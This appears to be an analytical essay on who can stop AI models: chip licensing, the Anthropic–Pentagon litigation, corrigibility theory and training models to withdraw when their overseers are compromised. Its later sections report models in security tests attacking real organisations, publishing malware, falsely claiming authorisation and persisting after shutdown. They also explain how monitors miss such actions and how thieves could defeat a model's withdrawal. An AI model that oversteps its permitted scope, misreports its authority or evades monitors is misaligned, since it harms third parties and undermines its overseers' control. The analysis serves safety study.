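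Licensed chips would restore some power to stop open models, but a simple on/off licence would also stop everything else on the chip. Petrie suggests that later designs could license particular weights. A list of forbidden models would be easy to evade, because even slight retraining gives the weights a new hash. The licence would have to list permitted models instead, so operators would need approval for every version they retrained. That would remove much of the freedom that leads people to choose open models. It would also let the authoriser shut down models that their own vendors cannot.

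Chip licensing would not control many open-weight models, because compressed versions run on ordinary personal computers and the licensing proposals concern powerful AI hardware. It might still cover the largest open models, which need many such chips, but it depends on mechanisms that Ansari considers years from use. It therefore cannot yet replace careful decisions about which weights to release.

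### Objections to an off switch in the chip

In August 2025, NVIDIA wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company listed machines that contain its chips, such as medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-control systems, and objected to controls that could disable them without the user's knowledge or consent. An expiring licence would not be secret, because the operator has to fetch each one. Rules like those proposed for flexHEG could also require licences only for very large computations, which would exempt a hospital's scanner. But an operator who has to accept licences to buy any powerful chip has given little meaningful consent, and a hospital that runs a large AI model would still depend on the authoriser for licences.

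Petrie's remedies for stolen and destroyed keys partly address NVIDIA's complaint about single points of failure. They help less if one government can give orders to all the key holders, or if every chip contains the same faulty circuit. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the security blocks could stop legitimate users from using their chips, and expects chip makers to prevent this with the testing they already use for other circuits.

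NVIDIA had a commercial reason to write its statement when it did. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators had summoned the company's executives the week before over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in its H20 chips. NVIDIA published its reply in English and Chinese. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the chips contained kill switches, spyware or backdoors. China's questions don't prove that the chips had any of these, but they show that a foreign government may suspect a hidden switch even when the maker denies it. A real switch would give buyers a stronger reason to consider other suppliers.

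A few countries, above all the United States, could gain the power to disable computers that other countries depend on. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones. According to figures Gomes cites, about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance is in the United States and about 15% is in China. Supporters of international control often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, but Ansari notes that it works with the consent of its members and can't switch off their reactors.

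Supporters reply that a quorum of states could hold the power jointly. This would protect a country much better than a promise from Washington if the members were independent enough and the renewal rule didn't give each of them a veto. But nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail, and governments would have to agree on its members before they could agree on any stop. The export directive of June 2026, which cut off foreign users of two AI models, also gave other countries a recent example of the leverage they fear.

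Nobody can add security blocks to chips that have already been made. Petrie expects new hardware to take years to design and longer still to replace the old. He cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the blocks, chips from before the change would provide only about 4% of the total after four years. They would matter much less for training the most advanced models, which needs ever more computing power. But they would still provide as much computing power as they do today, and could go on running today's models for as long as they lasted.

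The scheme also depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. Ansari warns that this may change while the technology is still in development. Buyers who feared an American off switch could help bring this about by buying chips elsewhere.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring companies to track AI chips, but not to giving anyone the power to switch them off. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent chips from being smuggled into China. Gomes cites a US case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early version of the text, says that better checks could allow larger and simpler shipments to partner countries.

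The bill would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options in the draft: inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, or signals from the chips. Only the last needs a technical function in the chip or its software.

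In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." NVIDIA never put this in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm it. The company's announcement later that month makes the claim more believable, at least for software tracking.

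The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. By July, senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to include it and two other chip export bills. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a Politico report that he had not previously signalled support for the measures.

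As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in this form, US officials will find it easier to detect that a chip has moved but will still be unable to switch it off. To stop a model, they would have to order a company to act, as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act envisages.

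## Claude on US military networks, beyond its vendor's reach

Until chips can enforce licences, a model on a customer's isolated network runs for as long as the customer wants. The best-documented example is Claude on the networks of the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. In February 2026 the department moved to ban Anthropic as a supplier, partly because officials believed the company could switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the lawsuits made public how a deployment without vendor access works.

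### How the deployment works

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the defence department has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to the August 2026 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic supplies a finished model to the department or one of its main contractors and plays no further part in deploying it.

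The installed model's weights stay fixed however long people use it. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. The commercial version of Claude, by contrast, has safeguards that can sometimes intervene during use.

Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. Only the contract enforces these limits. If the department broke them, Claude Gov would not alert Anthropic. The company would have to find out some other way, then complain or go to court.

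Anthropic also can't patch an installed model the way a software company patches a program, so it has to train a full replacement. Third-party cloud providers and the department test the new model's security and behaviour before anyone uses it for real work. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its responses with baselines and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and the department decides when to install the new model.

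Most of this account comes from two Anthropic executives, and the company had an interest in showing that it had no control. But the government knew enough about the systems to contradict them and did not. It had also begun auditing its Anthropic software for intrusions, and in court it did not claim to have found any wrongdoing.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools. It told Anthropic to remove every usage limit and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move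 to another vendor.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused, a legal label that lets the department exclude a supplier from its systems.

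Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over companies whose products it needs for national defence. He would declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

The department chose the supply chain label, so neither court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act allows such an order. The limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were in the contract, so lifting them would not have required changing the installed model. But if Claude refused a task because of its training, the government would have needed a different model, and might have tried to make Anthropic's engineers train one. Apple resisted a much smaller demand in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple's engineers to write software for a single phone.

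Anthropic refused the department's terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the department and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military suppliers to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The government later conceded that no law authorised that last instruction.

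### What the Pentagon feared

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during "ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the department had crossed one of its red lines. He also feared that Anthropic could build hidden biases or backdoors into a model, and that Claude might get worse as the company introduced new data.

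Two incidents had added to the department's distrust. Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross a red line. In a fast-moving operation, a commander might have had to choose between waiting for an answer and breaking the contract. Claude Gov would have kept running either way, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the rule.

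In the second incident, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while speaking to one of the department's software suppliers. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or objected to the operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection, and the government identified nothing the company had done to stop that use.

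Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared. In April, the company told the appeals court in Washington that it has no "kill switch" and loses all access once the department deploys Claude, according to *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026).

By the summer, the government no longer claimed in the California case that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. It argued instead that the company could secretly alter a future model before delivery to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". The department can rule out a remote shutdown by checking its network connections and the software around the model, but it can't check a model's training for such changes in the same way.

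### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and set the designation aside. She found it undisputed that the company could not access, change or stop Claude on military systems. In her view, the department had misunderstood how the technology worked, and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if the department had given it notice and a chance to respond.

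Lin also found the fear about future models unpersuasive. The department tests each model and decides when to install it, so she saw no emergency that could justify acting without notice. The government offered no evidence that its tests would miss a harmful change. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings people can't readily interpret. Many of the department's technology suppliers could try to hide something in an update, so this risk was not unique to Anthropic.

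The law at issue, section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering hidden acts, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its limits openly while negotiating a contract, and she thought being stubborn did not make a supplier an adversary.

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, violating the company's right to free speech. In his memo, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Government agencies later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. Lin doubted that officials who truly feared sabotage would have done these things.

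She drew the same inference from the threat to use the Defense Production Act, because that threat treated Anthropic as essential rather than dangerous. The threat is weaker evidence than Michael's email, because a government can consistently believe that it needs a product and that it can't rely on the company making it. Both beliefs would give it a reason to seek more control.

Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the vendor of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case. His objection applies even without a kill switch, because a dispute over permitted uses could disrupt planning while the model kept running. The uncertainty he describes is a good reason to choose another vendor, which Lin agreed the department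 was free to do, but a weaker reason to ban the company from work unrelated to the military.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a conflict.

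On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. It gives three main reasons. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users, and the dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

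None of these reasons requires Anthropic to have remote access. The department will keep needing new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes each one before handing it over. At the hearing in May, Katsas suggested leaving aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the department would still worry that the model was unpredictable. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) also reports the point that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might well add new red lines.

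Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that without the claim of a remote shutdown, the government had only a fear of future limits that its tests might not detect. Courthouse News quotes him as saying that the secretary could address this when deciding whether to buy new models, without invoking a blacklisting power that nobody had ever used.

The two courts were applying differently worded laws, which explains part of their disagreement:

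| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Restrictions in future models | No emergency, because the department tests each model and decides when to install it | Part of the support for excluding Claude |
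| Free speech | The government punished public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | It had to come before the designation | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The law before the appeals court is broader, but how much broader is debatable. It lists sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function and extracting data, followed by "otherwise manipulate". If the earlier examples limit that phrase, it covers only similar hostile interference. If not, it could cover a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks.

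Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the act more narrowly than the majority. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, where Dunbar said he agreed with her that it was "fundamental overreach". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues for a narrower reading. He objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words suggest lawmakers had different threats in mind.

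A practical argument supports the majority's reading. If a model refuses an urgent task, the soldiers who depend on it are in the same danger whether or not the vendor meant well. But vendors commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could let the department blacklist almost any vendor.

Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant a rehearing. It cites three major cases since 2018 in which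 the court reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

Both rulings stand for now because they concern separate designations. The government had already made this argument in September, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The department can therefore still exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them, even though Anthropic won its case against the wider ban.

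### Influence through training

Anthropic cannot interfere with a model installed on these networks, but it decides how the next one will tend to behave. Some of this influence is open, so a customer can learn about it before installing the model. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

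Even a well-meant restriction can obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the CDC and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC suspected Anthropic of malice or disliked how it handled the problem. Testing should catch many such refusals before a military deployment, because testers use prompts that resemble the department's real tasks.

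Hidden behaviour is much harder to find, because a model might misbehave only in rare situations or recognise that someone is testing it. The government's fear about future models therefore has more technical support than its lawyers gave the California court. But nobody presented evidence that Anthropic had hidden anything or planned to.

Every AI vendor poses this risk, including one that accepts "all lawful uses". The government said as much in California, arguing that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the department's contract rights. An intruder or disloyal employee could also reach the military this way by tampering with a vendor's training. The vendor's signature would not reveal the tampering, just as SolarWinds' signature did not reveal the tampering with its software.

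The department could avoid the risk from new versions by keeping a tested model for longer. It would then keep that model's known faults and use an older system while others moved to better ones. It could also buy models from several vendors and compare their answers, which might expose a bias in one of them but not a flaw they all share.

### Who can stop a faulty model

The department can stop Claude on its own systems. A cloud provider or contractor that runs the machines probably has the technical means too, but its contract may forbid it to act alone. Anthropic can only warn them, offer a replacement or decline to supply more models.

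This arrangement protects the department from several forms of capture. Someone who broke into Anthropic could not use the company's systems to read the military's prompts or turn off its models. Nor could a government reach the installed copies by giving Anthropic an order. When the US directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers, the company could not have disabled a copy on an isolated military network.

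This arrangement also makes urgent corrections slower. Suppose Anthropic discovers that one of its models misreads a common date format and so puts events in the wrong order when it summarizes reports. Anthropic can withdraw the version it hosts the same day. For a copy on a military network, it has to tell the department, which then decides whether to stop using the model. For a lasting repair, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the cloud provider and the department have to test it. Meanwhile, the department could return to an older model if it has kept one, or have people check the dates.

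If the fault appears only in classified work, Anthropic may never hear of it. The department's staff have to notice it, and may have to describe it to the company without revealing the classified material that caused it. The monitor's risk scores might help the staff find the fault, but Anthropic can't see those scores.

The department may also hesitate to stop a model during an operation that depends on it, just as a vendor may hesitate to withdraw a profitable product. A second approved model, preferably from another vendor, would make it easier to stop the first. It would also reduce the department's dependence on any one company's red lines.

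Anthropic can do little more than warn the department, so its warnings only help if the department believes them. In early 2026 the department treated one executive's question about an operation as a sign of hostility. If Anthropic had then reported a dangerous fault in Claude, officials might have suspected another attempt to control how they used it. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what evidence Anthropic should provide, who in the department should receive it and how quickly that person has to decide.

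## Training a model to withdraw when its overseers are compromised

Once a model runs where its vendor can't reach it, as Claude does on US military networks, the vendor can influence it only through the training it has already done. That training could also guard against capture. A thief who copies the weights also copies the model's trained behavior, which could include ceasing to help people who have no right to control it.

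It is hard to say exactly when a model should withdraw. A model that accepts correction from whoever holds the controls will obey a thief as readily as its vendor. If it first judges whether those people are legitimate, it may wrongly refuse its rightful overseers, possibly while they are trying to repair the fault that caused the mistake.

### Corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) expect such a system to do at least four things: let its programmers alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving them, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and remain correctable as it changes itself or builds other systems.

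An agent that pursues almost any goal can usually achieve more of it by continuing to run. It therefore has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if its programmers gave it the wrong goal by mistake. To study this problem, Soares and colleagues imagined an agent with a shutdown button and a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. The agent always picks the action with the highest expected score. They wanted a formula that meets five conditions:

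- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
- Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to give the agent a fixed score for shutting down when told to. If the score is too low, the agent gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button, and if it is too high, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by causing harm on purpose.

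A more careful formula adjusts the score so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. But such an agent would not give up even a tiny amount of its score to make the machines it builds obey shutdown commands. It also acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent therefore values this plan at 10 and prefers it to watching. Soares and colleagues found no formula that met all five conditions.

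They also assumed that the programmers would press the shutdown button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) defines a corrigible agent as one that does not resist changes by "authorized parties", which leaves open how the agent would know who is authorised. Nayebi (2026) still starts from the same five conditions. A model that withdraws when it suspects it has been stolen does not fit these conditions well, because withdrawing is close to pressing its own shutdown button.

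### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a reason to accept correction. The robot tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A perfectly informed human would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better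 if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

They then let the human make mistakes, which are rarer when more is at stake. In their formula, the human allows an action worth *U* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a less reliable human. Applied to this example, the formula gives:

| *β* | Chance of allowing the good action | Chance of allowing the bad action | Value of waiting |
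|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always right) | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| 5 | 88% | 2% | 5.1 |
| 20 | 62% | 27% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 55% | 40% | 0.1 |
| Infinite (random choice) | 50% | 50% | −1 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze a robot whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². They show that the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is *σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *P*, where *S* measures how strongly the human's approval rises with the action's value and *P* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is most worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the human is reliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly describes how a robot has less incentive to let the human switch it off when it is too sure of its goal and knows the human to be irrational.

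A robot that stops deferring may act on its own judgment instead of withdrawing. In the example it would switch itself off, because acting is worth −2. But if the good outcome had a probability of 0.8, acting would be worth 4 and waiting for a human who chose at random would be worth only 2, so the robot would ignore the human and act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, for instance when a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool and the toddler can reach the off switch. But if a model wrongly distrusted its vendor, the same reasoning would lead to the loss of control that corrigibility is supposed to prevent.

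A thief who holds the switch is worse than an unreliable human. If the thief allowed the action only when it was harmful, waiting would be worth 0.4 × −20 = −8. The general result also covers this case, because waiting can't be the best choice if approval tends to fall as the action's value rises. However, the robot has to know whose interests count. The game has only one human, who holds the switch and is also the person the robot serves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second human to future work.

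The example also shows how suspicious a model should be before it withdraws. If such a thief holds the switch with probability *c*, and a perfectly informed human holds it otherwise, waiting is worth 6 − 14*c*. This is better than switching off until *c* reaches about 43%. If the bad outcome were −200 instead of −20, that threshold would fall to about 7%. The right threshold therefore depends on the task, and the model also needs a reasonable estimate of *c*.

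### What companies tell their models to do

Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct. In all these cases, Claude should still not deceive anyone, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

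The reason for ruling out resistance becomes clearer when the model might be wrong about who is in charge:

| What the model does | If its overseers are legitimate | If a thief controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps helping | It works normally | The thief has a working model |
| Withdraws | Its work stops, but the overseers can still correct it | The thief gets little from it until they retrain it |
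| Resists | The overseers may lose control of it | It might hinder the thief |

A model that withdraws by mistake stops working when it shouldn't, which could be serious in a hospital, but people can notice the error and repair the model. Mistaken resistance could prevent that repair. The constitution is also meant to avoid doubt about whether resistance in a particular case follows the rules. If Claude ever resists shutdown, investigators can treat it as a fault without first deciding whether Claude was right about its overseers.

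OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relies on a chain of command in which models should follow the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The Spec also forbids models from adopting aims of their own, such as self-preservation or evading shutdown. These rules make a model less likely to overrule its overseers on moral grounds. But a chain of command only helps against an impostor if the model, or the software around it, can tell who is giving the orders.

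Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The 37-page document is meant to keep humans in meaningful control as AI becomes more capable than they are (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It covers the company's in-house AI (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026) and ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

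All three companies want their models to accept shutdown. A thief who shuts down a stolen copy does limited harm, because they only lose the use of it. An intruder who shuts down a hospital's copy does more damage, but keys and approvals outside the model defend against that better than the model's own judgement.

A model can also refuse many dangerous requests without working out who is asking. If it refuses to help anyone make a biological weapon, it will also refuse someone who has stolen it. It does need to judge legitimacy for tasks that are acceptable for some people and not for others, such as planning a military operation or changing another model's training. Legal orders make this judgement especially difficult. If a government lawfully compelled Anthropic to retrain Claude for a purpose the company opposed, people would disagree about whether Claude's overseers were still legitimate,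 and Claude would have no better way to settle the question than they would.

### Hidden loyalties

People who work for a vendor have the best opportunity to capture its model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. In the past, such a group needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. AI systems that did their work might make that cooperation unnecessary.

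The report describes two kinds of loyalty that would make a coup easier. A head of state or company executive might openly demand AI systems that obey them personally. Or an insider might secretly train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If companies use such a model to help build its successors, it might pass its loyalty on. Armed forces might eventually use systems with the same hidden loyalty, even though no one in the chain of command chose it.

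Anthropic's constitution partly addresses open attempts at capture. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier or official might refuse. But this doesn't protect against a hidden loyalty, because the insider who planted it has changed the training that the refusal depends on. The model would treat the insider as its rightful overseer and have no reason to withdraw.

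The Forethought report therefore recommends checks by people as well as rules for models. Under its proposals, companies would audit their models for secret loyalties, guard the training process against tampering and avoid giving a few people exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Requiring several people to approve each training run would make it harder for one insider to start an unauthorised one. This would help less if the company's leaders were planning the coup, since they could choose who approves.

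### How well models judge their situation

A rule that tells a model to withdraw on strong evidence works only if the model recognises strong evidence. The best public test of this was accidental. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents on 30 July.

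Anthropic at first thought the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. In a fuller assessment that September, it concluded that some of them had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The most worrying case involved Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence outside the task. When researchers showed the same outputs one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems.

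Researchers also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, they gave it stronger signs that the situation was real. It then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the software by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

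Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the last thing it read was a reminder of which systems the task covered, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This suggests that a model deep in a task might notice a sign of theft and still carry on. A vendor would also have to test a withdrawal rule with staged thefts, so a model might dismiss a real theft as another exercise, much as Mythos 5 dismissed the real internet as part of an exercise.

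Opus 4.7 made a mistake that bears more directly on who is in charge. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's system, it always conceded that it had no permission.

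More evidence that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7's behaviour, but evidence about permission did. In replays, the model took some action against the company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on the system forbidding access cut this to about 23%, mostly read-only actions, and a firmer note in the user's turn cut it to zero. The model's obedience to these notices is encouraging, but a thief can just as easily write a false statement of permission, and a model that relies on such text may believe that too. An attacker without any key could also make a healthy model withdraw by sending it convincing but false evidence of theft.

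An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times and eventually broke into an outside party's system. An internal research model kept looking for its target after the test environment had shut it down, and attacked other systems. In replays that gave this model a way to end the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding the target gone. A model trained to withdraw therefore also needs a working way to stop and a person who will see that it has stopped.

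These incidents are only indirect evidence about stolen models. They happened in hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The errors it studied also tended towards continuing the task, so they are better evidence about missed warnings than about false alarms. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Even the 30% rate is far too high to rely on a model's judgement alone.

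A second program that reads the model's reasoning can make the same mistake. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

### What a thief can do about a model that withdraws

A thief controls everything a stolen model reads. If the model notices something suspicious and withdraws, the thief can delete the conversation and start again without the clue, because the weights don't change and the new conversation has no record of the old one. Giving the model a tool to check its vendor's signature wouldn't help much, since the thief also controls the software that reports the result.

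Whoever holds the weights can also retrain the model. In one experiment, ten training examples were enough to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Training a newer model to stop withdrawing might take more work, but a thief with the weights can keep trying in private, and under Anthropic's rule Claude should not resist. Keeping the weights encrypted until attested hardware requests the key is a better defence, because it doesn't depend on the model noticing that its overseers are compromised.

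Training a model to withdraw is more useful against people who can use the model but can't retrain it, such as an intruder in a customer's account or an employee without access to the training systems. They can still mislead the model about who they are. But if it refuses them, they can't remove the refusal without a training run, which the vendor can require several people to approve.
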